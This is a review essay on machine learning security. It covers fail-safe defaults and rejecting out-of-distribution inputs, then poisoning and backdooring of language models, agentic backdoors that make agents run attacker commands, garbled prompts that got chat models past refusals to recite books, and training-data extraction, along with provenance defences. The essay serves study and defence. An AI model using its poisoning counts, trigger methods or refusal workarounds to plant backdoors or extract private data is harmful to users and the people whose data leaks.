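# Fail-Safe Defaults and the Rejection of Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Machine Learning Security

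## Why models answer inputs they were never trained for, and what denying by default means

Machine learning security studies how programs that learn from data behave under attack, and how to build them so that attacks do less harm. Many of these programs are classifiers, which assign an input, such as a photograph or a patient's records, to one of a fixed set of classes using a rule fitted to labelled examples. A classifier assigns a class to any input in the right format, so one trained on cats and dogs will label a photograph of a bus "cat" or "dog". The photograph is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one that does not come from the distribution behind the training data, and attackers have good reason to look for such inputs.

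Fail-safe default is an old rule in computer security that says to deny access unless there is a positive reason to grant it. A classifier that follows this rule needs one more possible output, "no answer", which the literature calls rejection or abstention. It gives no answer by default and makes a prediction only when there is a reason to trust the prediction. An ordinary classifier predicts by default because of how people train it.

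### One distribution, independent draws

Almost every learning algorithm assumes that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) compares this founding assumption of the field to the basic abstractions on which programmers build. He grants that it holds for many successful applications, including machine translation and the game of Go.

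The mathematics shows how much rests on it. Let p(x, y) be the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y, let h be the classifier, and let L be a loss that measures how far a prediction is from the true label. The quantity to minimise is the risk, the expected loss over p:

R(h) = E[ L(h(x), y) ]

Nobody can compute this, because nobody has p. What the trainer has is a sample of m labelled examples, and so, as Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, set out, training minimises the average loss on the sample instead:

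R_emp(h) = (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

By the law of large numbers, the average over independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) examples from p approaches the expectation as the number of examples grows. For the same reason, accuracy on a held-out test set can estimate accuracy on new examples from p, and so can cross-validation, which tests on each part of the data in turn. All of these results apply only to examples drawn from p.

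Varshney and Alemzadeh identify two ways the tie can fail. The sample may come from a distribution other than the true one, or it may come from the true one but leave large regions of the input space empty because p is very small there. In an empty region, h still has a value, but that value reflects the form of function the designer chose rather than any data.

### Why some class always wins

A neural network classifier ends in a row of raw scores, one per class. Write oⱼ for the score of class j. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

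p(y = j | x) = exp(oⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(oᵢ)

Every exponential is positive and the denominator is their sum, so the probabilities of the known classes add up to one for any input x, leaving no probability for "none of these". Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls the underlying premise the closed-set assumption. For a model trained on cats and dogs, this means assuming that no other classes exist. The opposite premise, the open-set assumption, allows any number of other classes to appear when the model is in use.

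Training with the usual objective, cross-entropy, makes matters worse. The loss on each training example is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the labeled class, so it reaches zero only at p = 1. Papernot interprets this loss as treating every training point as wholly unambiguous and deserving of 100% confidence. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) notes that the pressure toward full confidence is the same whether the example lies close to the typical member of its class or far from the typical members of every class.

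Papernot gives the example of a medical insurer's risk model with three classes: high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. The insurer feeds it the records of a nearsighted patient. None of the classes concerns eyesight, but the softmax has exactly three outputs, and one of them has to be the highest. Suppose the raw scores are 1, 0 and 4 (invented numbers). Their exponentials are about 2.7, 1 and 54.6, and dividing each by their sum gives 4.7% for high cancer risk, 1.7% for high diabetes risk and 93.6% for low risk.

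Subtracting ten from every score leaves these percentages unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A patient who fits "low risk" well can therefore produce the same output as one who fits no category but fits "low risk" least badly. Doubling every score raises the 93.6% to 99.7% without changing the ranking.

A model that labels a nearsighted person with no sign of cancer or diabetes "low risk" may be correct, but only by luck. "Low risk" is a class with its own training examples, not a default for patients who fit no other class, and slightly different scores would have put the same patient in the diabetes class. Papernot adds that the problem would remain even if training had recovered the underlying distribution perfectly, so more data of the same kind would not fix it. The insurer would still be asking for a correct prediction on an input that nobody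 has established the model can handle.

*An Empirical Study of Open-Set Gesture Recognition on WiFi BVP Features* reports on a network that recognises hand gestures from their effect on WiFi signals. The researchers trained it on five gestures and tested it with a sixth, repeating this for six different left-out gestures. The network assigned between 49.7% and 74.3% of the unknown samples to one of the five known classes with a softmax confidence above 0.8. Mean confidence was 0.760 to 0.834 on unknown gestures and 0.903 to 0.913 on known ones. A confidence cut-off could exploit this gap, but the gap is narrow. *Advanced vision transformers and open-set learning for robust mosquito classification* describes a model for ten mosquito classes that labelled an ant *Aedes albopictus* with confidence 0.54, a butterfly *Aedes aegypti* with 0.71 and a bee *Culex quinquefasciatus* with 0.87. These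 few pictures are weak evidence of how often such errors occur, but they show that a model can give a confident wrong answer even to an ordinary input.

### How the data can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it receives in use. The joint distribution can be factored in two ways, p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y), and the standard classification sorts shifts by which factor changes. The definitions below follow *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025).

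Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same at night, but the contrast and brightness are unlike anything in the training set.

Label shift is a change in p(y) while p(x | y) stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common but produces the same symptoms. In concept shift, p(y | x) changes while p(x) does not. For example, the same soft drink has different names in different parts of the United States. Both examples come from *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*.

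Inputs can also belong to classes that the training set never contained, as with the ant and the bee. The terminology for this is inconsistent. Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with a new class appearing, Valdenegro-Toro mentions new classes under covariate shift, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reserves the term "semantic shift" for them. It seems best to treat unseen classes separately, because they are the only case in which every label the classifier can output is wrong. The pedestrian at night has a correct label among the available ones, whereas the only correct response to the bee is to reject it.

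The kinds of shift also differ in how well a check on single inputs can detect them, so rejecting unusual inputs helps with only some kinds. Night images and bees look different from the training data. Under label shift, each patient looks ordinary and only the proportions differ. Concept shift can be impossible to detect from the inputs alone. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical world in which all cats become "dogs" overnight and all dogs become "cats", while the images stay the same.

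The textbook correction for covariate shift cannot replace refusing to answer OOD inputs, because it works only if the old distribution gave every new input some chance of occurring. It gives each training example a weight, the ratio of its probability under the new distribution to its probability under the old one, and retrains. For OOD inputs the old probability is zero, so the weight is infinite and the method fails.

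### Shift that someone chooses

Natural shift can do great damage, but no one causes it in order to defeat a model. Nightfall changes the images a camera records, and shoppers change their habits with the seasons, which *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) cites as covariate shift in payment data.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, explains how an attacker can violate both parts of the assumption that inputs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). The attacker can send unusual inputs, such as a doctored stop sign, so the inputs are no longer identically distributed. The attacker can also search for a single input that causes a mistake and send it every time, so the inputs are no longer independent. If a model has a reported accuracy of 99%, an honest user meets an error about once in a hundred tries, but an attacker who has found one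 of the errors and can resubmit it succeeds on every try.

*A Research Agenda* (2019) notes that designers assume test data comes from one distribution, p_data, while the adversary supplies examples from another, p_adv. Most research keeps the two close together by starting from a natural example and allowing only a tiny change to it. These experiments are tidy, but Goodfellow says plainly that they are tools for basic research and do not model real attacks. An attacker need not stay near natural data or be subtle. His example is an apple in a mesh bag, which he photographed with his phone and which a state-of-the-art vision model tagged only as "material".

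Ordinary self-interest can also change a model's inputs, a case between natural changes such as weather and deliberate attacks. Dive into Deep Learning describes a lender whose model finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay and applicants in sneakers default. Once the lender acts on this, all the applicants wear Oxfords without becoming any more creditworthy. Papernot adapts Goodhart's remark about measures that become targets: "when a model becomes a target, it starts to be vulnerable."

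*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) says that in most security tasks it is difficult, if not impossible, to predict how the data will change. If so, a defender can't list every bad input in advance, and a system that answers everything not on the list will also answer the attacks that the list leaves out.

### Permission rather than exclusion

Designers of shared computers faced the same difficulty. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight principles for protecting the information stored in such machines. One of them, which they say E. Glaser suggested in 1965, is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." No one has access by default, and the protection scheme identifies the conditions for granting it.

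Saltzer and Schroeder base their argument on what happens when a designer makes a mistake. Suppose a file has a list of the people who may read it, and the administrator leaves out a colleague by mistake. The colleague cannot open the file and complains, and the administrator corrects the list. If the list instead names the people who may not read the file, an intruder who is left off it can read the file, and nobody complains. Mistakes in a mechanism that grants permission therefore tend to refuse access, which is safe and soon noticed, while mistakes in one that excludes people tend to allow access and may go unnoticed in normal use for as long as the system runs. Saltzer and Schroeder add that some objects in any large system will get too little thought, and that it is better for those to be closed than open.

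Complete mediation, another of the eight principles, means the system checks every access to every object for authority, during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. This requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. It also gives designers reason to be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

Both principles are still relevant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) restates complete mediation for AI agents as a requirement that a reference monitor, the component between a requester and a resource, validate every request from the untrusted part of the system.

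By this standard a softmax classifier is open by default. Does the 1975 argument carry over to it? The asymmetry between the two kinds of mistake largely does. A customer whom the insurer's system wrongly refuses will telephone, whereas a nearsighted patient with a wrong risk class gets a wrongly priced policy and may never find out. (Where no person waits for the answer, refusals can pile up quietly too.)

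Denying by default is harder when the permitted items cannot be listed. Ruohonen (2024), in *SoK*, a review of 148 papers on safe and secure defaults, observes that lists of permitted items conform to the principle of fail-safe defaults and lists of forbidden items violate it. Web browsers nevertheless rely on lists of forbidden sites, because nobody could list the billions of legitimate ones. Nobody can list all the legitimate inputs to a classifier either, such as every acceptable photograph, so permission has to rest on a general test of whether an input belongs, and that test is an estimate that can be wrong.

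### Papernot's translation

Machine learning already had a form of refusal called the "reject option", in which a model reports that it cannot give a reliable prediction and a human operator usually takes over. Varshney and Alemzadeh connect this option with the fuses and dead man's switches of safety engineering. Papernot's contribution was to go through the 1975 principles one at a time and ask what each would require of a learned model under attack.

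Papernot's simplest proposal for fail-safe defaults at test time is that the system withhold low-confidence predictions. For training time, he considers a model that keeps learning from incoming data. For each new batch, the defender computes a candidate model and compares its performance with the current model's on a holdout set. The candidate replaces the current model if performance changes little; otherwise, the defender discards both the candidate and the batch. Papernot likens this to a sandbox, the closed environment in which security engineers run untrusted programs.

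Complete mediation requires control over who may use the model and see its predictions. Papernot also applies it to the data. Defenders who cannot verify the integrity of training and test data are exposed to poisoning (someone alters the training data), evasion (someone picks an input that makes the model err) and privacy attacks (someone recovers information about the training data). They will also have trouble applying fail-safe defaults, because they have no basis for granting permission.

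Admission control, as Papernot calls it, combines the two principles. The system runs the model on an input inside a sandbox, examines the input and output together, and releases the output only if the pair passes. The check should stop both inputs built to cause a wrong prediction and reconnaissance, such as queries an attacker uses to build a private copy of the model to practise on. An ordinary reference monitor could start by identifying the user, but many services that run on learned models, such as search engines, barely authenticate their users, so the decision has to be based on the query and the answer. Papernot describes this task as difficult because the true distribution is unknown.

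He calls withholding uncertain predictions "not a perfect mechanism", because an adversary will probably adapt the attack to the particular threshold. The check on training batches forces a poisoner to introduce changes gradually, which is slower but still possible. Confidence is especially unreliable, because whoever controls the input can influence the size of the raw scores and so deliberately do what the doubling did in the insurance example. High confidence means only that the training data suggests no rival label, not that the data is relevant to the input. Tightening the check catches more attacks but often causes more false rejections, or refusals of legitimate inputs.

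The defender's extra work forces an attacker to spend more resources. Papernot thinks security normally works this way, and cites the computer scientist Butler Lampson for the view that no real-world system is perfectly secure. Houses are easy to break into and credit cards are easy to forge, but people still protect them, up to the point where more protection would cost more than recovering from the occasional loss.

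## How unverified data opens the way to poisoning, evasion and privacy attacks

Papernot links poisoning, evasion and privacy attacks to data that the defender cannot verify. To verify it, the defender would need data provenance, a verifiable record of where the data came from, who handled it and whether anyone changed it. Datasets gathered from the web rarely have such a record.

An earlier survey, *SoK: Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), follows data through the whole system, not only the learning algorithm. It argues that most attacks work by making the data a model learns from differ from the data it receives in use. The attacker can alter either one. The table lists the points at which data usually goes unchecked.

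| Point in the system | What the defender usually fails to verify | What this permits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collection | Who wrote the content, and whether it is still what the curator saw | Poisoning |
| Labelling | Whether the label fits the content | Poisoning |
| Training | What the examples teach the model besides the intended task | Backdoors, and poisoning that increases later leaks |
| Queries | Who is asking, and whether the input resembles the training data | Evasion and privacy attacks |
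| Answers | Whether the output gives away training data | Privacy attacks |

Answers are the odd case. A model can leak genuine records to a genuine user, and this is where Papernot's claim is weakest.

### Collection and labelling

Attackers may poison training data to make a model worse at everything or to make it get one particular input wrong. They may also plant a backdoor, which makes the model do something they chose when a trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in its input. The model otherwise behaves normally, and ordinary tests do not contain the trigger, so it can pass them all.

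Hundreds of papers studied the consequences of an attacker changing a training set, on the assumption that this was possible. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could do it. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with a caption for each, because the images themselves would take too much storage or belong to other people. Anyone who wants to train a model downloads the images from those addresses, often long after the curator compiled the list. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one controls what its addresses return.

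The captions do not change, so a new picture is paired with an old caption, which is wrong even though nobody tampered with it.

Carlini and colleagues calculated that in August 2022 an attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, would have cost $60. Earlier poisoning attacks had succeeded with about that share, though in those experiments the attacker also wrote the captions.

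An attacker can also poison datasets that copy Wikipedia by timing a false edit, because the copying follows a predictable schedule. Editors undo vandalism within minutes on average, but an edit that is live when the copy is made stays in that copy for good. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. They warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six have since adopted integrity checks, which compare each download with a fingerprint of what the curator saw.

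Such a check can show that content has not changed since the curator listed it. It cannot show that the author was honest in the first place, and on many web pages the author may be anyone who fills in a comment box. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 sampled pages. When they swapped in text of their own, 71.9% of it survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages that got this far passed the usual filters for language and quality. The product is the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

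0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is 0.13% of pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus. The filters evaluate whole documents, so whether a planted comment is kept depends largely on the rest of the page. Graf and colleagues used saved copies of pages rather than live sites, and only one open set of filters, so the figure for a company's private pipeline could be quite different. Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but they failed the same test because browsers load them separately, so their text is missing from the version the crawler saves.

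The people who supply training data may also be unverified. Developers often get the smaller datasets for the later stages of training from outside contractors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker could infiltrate a contractor, though few people have studied how practical that would be.

### How much poison it takes

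Until 2025, experiments on poisoning language models from the start of training assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. This assumption makes poisoning large models seem impractical, because they train on so much text that an attacker could not plausibly plant 0.1% of it.

Souly and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents. They trained 72 language models, programs that predict the next piece of a text, from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The larger models trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens, or word fragments. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

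Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for the backdoor to work at every model size, while 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 already means visibly broken text, and by the end of training the increase exceeded 200.

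The researchers also planted a trigger in a model with 6.9 billion parameters that switched its output from English to German. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true when they fine-tuned a finished chat model, training it further on a small dataset, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

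Larger models learn more from each example, which may explain why adding clean data does not dilute the effect of the poison. Clean documents also never contain the trigger, so nothing in them contradicts the backdoor, and this probably matters too. A filter that removes nine in ten poisoned documents only raises the number an attacker must supply from 250 to 2,500, however large the training set is.

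Gibberish is easy to teach, however, and harder behaviours can take more than 250 poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters 161 times to plant a backdoor that makes an AI agent take a hidden extra action when the trigger appears. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered and their share of the data did not. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and 750 failed even where they made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000.

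Souly and colleagues also left open whether a backdoor planted at the start survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In their tests, further training on clean text gradually weakened the German trigger. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from raw text into agents that run commands on a user's computer, and poisoned only the first stage. With 0.1% of the text poisoned and an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the agent with 4 billion parameters ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. All three had trained on the same amount of text, so the difference came from model size.

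The poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones on general benchmarks, and without the trigger they almost never ran the command. The backdoor barely showed after the first training stage and emerged only after later training on entirely clean data had taught the model the format of a conversation.

With a rarer trigger the same attack did much worse, at 10.5% for the largest model. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, success fell to 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. That is ten times the number of documents that reliably produced gibberish, for a backdoor that seldom fires. (An agent with millions of users would still fire it fairly often.)

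Larger models may not always be easier to poison. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival, with no trigger. At a 0.1% poison rate, this shifted raw models of every size by about 19 to 21 percentage points. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the shift, while the largest, with 1.3 billion, kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend over a partly overlapping range of sizes. Perhaps ordinary fine-tuning weakens a general preference but leaves a triggered behaviour alone because the trigger never comes up, though nobody has tested this directly.

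An attacker who only wants to make a model worse does face dilution. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, as the poisoned share s of the training data grows, and fitted it with a power law:

Δ(s) ≈ C sᵃ

Here C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training. The simplest theory predicts a = 2. If the training objective depends smoothly on s, a small amount of poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to s. The clean model is at a minimum, where the loss is flat, so the damage grows with the square of that distance, and a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, a result Halder and colleagues reproduce in a simplified model where rare, extreme examples carry much of the signal. General damage therefore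 shrinks with the poison's share of the data, but a backdoor can survive at a tiny share if there are enough poisoned examples.

### Queries and evasion

After training, an attacker can still attempt evasion by choosing or altering the model's inputs. High test accuracy gives little protection. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues observe that a classifier could in principle reach 100% test accuracy and still be wrong on many inputs that the training distribution never produces.

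Keeping the model secret offers little protection against evasion. An attacker can train a substitute on the model's outputs and search for inputs that the substitute gets wrong. Different models share many of their errors, so these inputs often fool the original too.

Researchers who study tiny changes to an input usually set a numerical limit on the total change. Papernot objects that such limits make sense only for images. Program files and emails have no obvious equivalent, since changing one character may do nothing or may change the meaning completely.

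Spammers make changes that any reader can see, such as misspelling the names of drugs, putting full stops between letters and hiding their text in pictures. These changes work as long as the filter passes the message and the customer understands it. Conspicuous distortions can work on language models too. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper et al., 2026) reports that two commercial chat models refused a plain request to recite a book but complied when the request was garbled. For one book, one model complied after 258 variants and the other after 5,179. Prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions in a document that a language model will read, need not be subtle either.

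Better provenance would stop only some of these attacks. A trusted camera's signature on an image proves that nobody changed the file on its way to the model. If someone has put stickers on a stop sign, the image is still authentic, but the model may misread it. Papernot's claim holds for evasion only if "verifying" an input includes checking that the model has a basis for answering it, which is much harder than checking a signature.

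### Answers and privacy

Membership inference is a privacy attack in which the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set. Membership can be sensitive because taking part in a medical trial, for example, may reveal a diagnosis. In training-data extraction, the attacker recovers the content of the training data.

Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022), in *Truth Serum*, describe both as a guessing game. Someone trains a model on a dataset plus one secret item, and the attacker, who can only query the model, has to name the item from a list U of possibilities. For membership inference the list has two entries, a particular record and "nothing". For the extraction of a card number it has every possible card number. When the list is long, the attacker ranks the candidates from most to least likely, and the position of the true one measures the leak:

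exposure = log₂|U| − log₂(rank)

A random six-digit number has a million possibilities, or about 19.9 bits. The model has leaked all 19.9 bits if the true number comes first in the ranking, and the exposure is zero if it comes last.

Membership inference attacks work because training lowers a model's loss on its training examples. An unusually low loss on a record therefore suggests that the record was in the training data. To judge whether the loss is unusually low, attackers compare it with the loss of reference models, some trained with the record and some without it. For a typical record the comparison shows little, since the model would have learned the same thing from thousands of similar records. But the model can fit an unusual record, such as that of a patient with a rare disease, only by memorising it, so the loss is clearly lower when the record was in the training data.

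Open access makes the comparison easy. Many attacks need large numbers of queries, each of which may look harmless. If a service doesn't identify its users, its operators have trouble limiting these queries or noticing that they are related. Papernot suggests keeping logs and looking for bursts of queries that exactly match training records, though he adds that attackers will also target the logs.

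Poisoning can make privacy attacks far more effective. Tramèr and colleagues prove this for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by a majority vote among the k training examples closest to it. Suppose an attacker plants examples around a record so that the other votes are tied and the record's own vote decides the label. If the record is in the training set, the correct label wins by one vote. If it is absent, another planted example takes its place among the k closest, and the wrong label wins. The attacker can then determine with certainty, from a single query, whether the record was in the training set.

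Attacks on neural networks are less exact, but poisoning still has a large effect on privacy. Tramèr and colleagues added eight poisoned images to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The share of training-set members that an attacker could identify rose from 7% to 59%, with a false alarm for one non-member in a thousand. In a text model, 64 poisoned sentences cut the median number of guesses needed to find a secret six-digit number from 9,018 to 230, raising its exposure from about 6.8 to 12.1 bits. The risk increased most for the records that had been safest, because poisoning made ordinary records about as exposed as outliers.

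Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) extended this to larger models in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*. They used poisoned data to make language models memorise other people's secrets, such as identity numbers, and recovered up to 86% of them. The attacker had never seen the secrets but knew the layout of the records and had a similar model to practise on.

### Leaks from authentic data

Perfect provenance would stop only the privacy attacks that depend on poisoning, because the others need no false data. Before Tramèr and colleagues poisoned the training data, the attacker could already identify 7% of its members and recover a secret from it in 9,018 guesses, compared with about half a million for blind guessing.

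Membership inference against language models is a limited threat so far. Earlier studies reported good results, but many compared old texts from the training set with texts written after the model's cut-off date. An attack could do well on that test by detecting the distribution shift between old and new writing rather than memorization. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by drawing members and non-members at random from the same collection. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with up to a billion parameters. Under realistic training conditions, the probability that the attack gave a random member a higher score than a random non-member stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

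Repetition worsened the score, which rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when a model trained twice on half as much data. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how well membership inference worked on an example and how easily they could extract it, so a good result on one test is little evidence of a good result on the other.

Extraction attacks have produced more striking leaks. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) recovered gigabytes of training data from openly available models. ChatGPT, which had been trained to behave as a chat assistant, was harder to attack. But prompts unlike ordinary conversation made it abandon its usual style and emit training data at 150 times its normal rate. Chat training had suppressed the memorised text without removing it, so an unfamiliar input was enough to extract it.

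Rejecting unfamiliar inputs might have blocked that attack, but other prompts that work look familiar. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-J-6B, an open model whose training data had not been poisoned and included genuine emails from the energy company Enron. Given 5,000 nearly empty prompts, the model returned 374 different email addresses from those messages, averaged over three runs. The count excludes any addresses the model invented.

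In late 2025, commercial safeguards still did not reliably stop chat models from reproducing memorized text. Ahmed and colleagues tested four models from that year on the first Harry Potter novel. They recovered 95.8% of it nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok continued the text when simply asked to. This book was an extreme case, and most of their experiments with other books and models recovered 10% or less. The procedure still worked on some of the systems in December 2025, 90 days after the researchers had warned the companies.

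The problem extends beyond prose. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) reports the recovery of long training sequences from Evo 2 7B, a released genome model, using only the model's outputs.

Provenance does have a use here, because it tells a defender which records are private before training begins, and the defender can leave them out. For records that have to stay in, the defender needs a limit on how much any one of them can influence the model. Differential privacy is the standard way to state such a limit. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

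Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S]

Differential privacy with a small ε makes it hard for an observer to tell whether a particular record was in the dataset. The guarantee doesn't depend on the rest of the data, so, as Tramèr and colleagues note, it protects a record even in a poisoned dataset.

The protection differential privacy gives depends on ε. At ε = 1, one record can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most 2.7, but at ε = 8 the limit is nearly 3,000. Al Mamun and colleagues found that differentially private training stopped poisoned models from outputting the secrets. However, at settings that kept the model accurate enough to use, the researchers could still identify the right candidate by querying the loss. Noise strong enough to prevent this also made the model much less useful.

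## Verifying data sources and rejecting suspicious training data

A defender who wants a positive reason to admit training data can check the record of where the data came from or examine how the data affects a model. Checking records is the easier way to start because ordinary software security already has tools for it.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing one pixel of an image gives a completely different hash, and for the functions in current use, nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash as the first. When a dataset is a list of web addresses, the curator can publish the hash of each image beside its address. Anyone who later downloads an image can recompute its hash, and a match shows that it is the file the curator had. The US National Security Agency and its partners in Australia, New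 Zealand and Britain recommend this practice in *AI Data Security* (2025) and tell downloaders to discard any file that fails the check. The check rejects images changed by an attacker who has bought the website, but it also rejects some harmless images that the website has only recompressed.

A hash does not identify its publisher, and an attacker who can replace a file on a server can often replace the hash next to it. To prevent this, the publisher can add a digital signature by computing the file's hash and signing it with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. The NSA wants curators to sign the original data and wants each later revision to carry the signature of the person who made it. A signature proves only that someone with the key signed the file. An attacker may have stolen the key, or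 an honest curator may have overlooked the poisoned data.

Long-lived keys are easy to lose, so newer systems avoid them. *Sentry* (2025) adapts one of these, the software-signing service Sigstore, to machine learning files. A publisher logs in to an existing account to prove their identity, then signs the file, and a public log records the identity and the signature. The log does not record how the file reached the user. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that a signed file has the same signature on two download sites, so a user cannot tell from the signature which site supplied it.

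A signed processing log records what people did to the data between collection and training. The NSA recommends an append-only database, in which anyone who permanently crops or resizes an image adds a new entry and leaves the old one in place. Before each training run, the software verifies the database's certificate. If the check fails, the guidance is to abort the run, which is a fail-safe default, and audit the whole database.

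Such a log shows that nobody has secretly changed its entries, but the entries may have been false when they were written. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) reduces this risk by running parts of the pipeline on trusted hardware, which isolates a computation and can provide evidence of which program ran. The data used in training may also differ from the data the developer was supposed to use. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) addresses this with cryptographic proofs of which batches and updates a training run used.

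All of this evidence concerns the data's history, which can be clean even when the data is harmful. A comment poisoned before the curator computed the hash will pass all of these checks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns that hashes and signatures verify data only against its source and don't detect any change made before publication. Agencies from seven other countries support this guidance, which the Centre updated in March 2026.

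Data crawled from the web is even harder to verify, because no curator approved an original version to compare it with. The NSA suggests relying on consensus, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. If the rule requires five sites, an attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents has to place 1,250 copies. The rule also discards the large amount of web data that appears only once. The NSA advises organisations that cannot check crawled data properly not to use it for now.

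The NSA recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples when these are few. This may help very little against a backdoor, because Souly and colleagues later found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data.

### Accepting inputs only from verified sources

Most websites don't digitally sign the data they serve, so people who download it can't prove to others where it came from. *Props for Machine-Learning Security* (Juels and Koushanfar, 2024) gives the example of a patient, Alice, who wants to give her health record to a company that is training a diagnostic model. She can download the record from her hospital's website over an encrypted connection, so she can be confident that it came from the hospital. But the company only receives a PDF, which Alice could have edited or made up.

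The proposed solution is a protected pipeline, or "prop", which carries proof of origin along with the data. It uses an oracle, a tool from blockchain systems that fetches data from a website and proves its source to a third party. Some oracles run the connection inside trusted hardware, and others use cryptography to prove facts about the encrypted session. The hospital does not have to change its servers or even know about the arrangement. Alice can also remove her name and address first. The proof then states which filter she applied, and the company can choose to accept only approved filters.

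A pipeline can support prediction as well as training, but prediction also requires proof that a particular model produced the output from the authenticated input. In another of Juels and Koushanfar's examples, a loan applicant runs the lender's model on his own phone, using documents from approved banks, and sends only the decision and the proof, so the lender never holds his bank statements.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that authenticating data sources would stop. A loan applicant adds hidden text to the PDF of his bank statement, so that the lender's model reads a larger balance while a loan officer who opens the file notices nothing wrong. If the lender accepts only statements that an oracle has authenticated, the applicant can no longer submit any file he likes. He can still influence what the bank records, perhaps by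 borrowing money from a friend for the last week of the month, but he is limited to statements that the bank's own systems would produce, which are a much smaller set than all possible PDFs.

Narrowing the accepted inputs this way also makes privacy attacks harder, since it rules out most unusual queries. Documents from a bank also identify the customer, so the operator can limit queries per person, and an attacker can't get around the limit by opening extra accounts.

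It is unknown how much safety this adds. Allen and colleagues say that how to measure an attacker's remaining power when inputs come from authenticated sources is an open question. They also note that a trusted source can carry manipulated content. For example, a post can be authenticated as coming from a social network no matter who wrote it. Researchers have also repeatedly extracted secrets from trusted hardware through side channels, such as the timing of its operations. Finally, the system gives no answer to honest applicants whose banks are not on the approved list.

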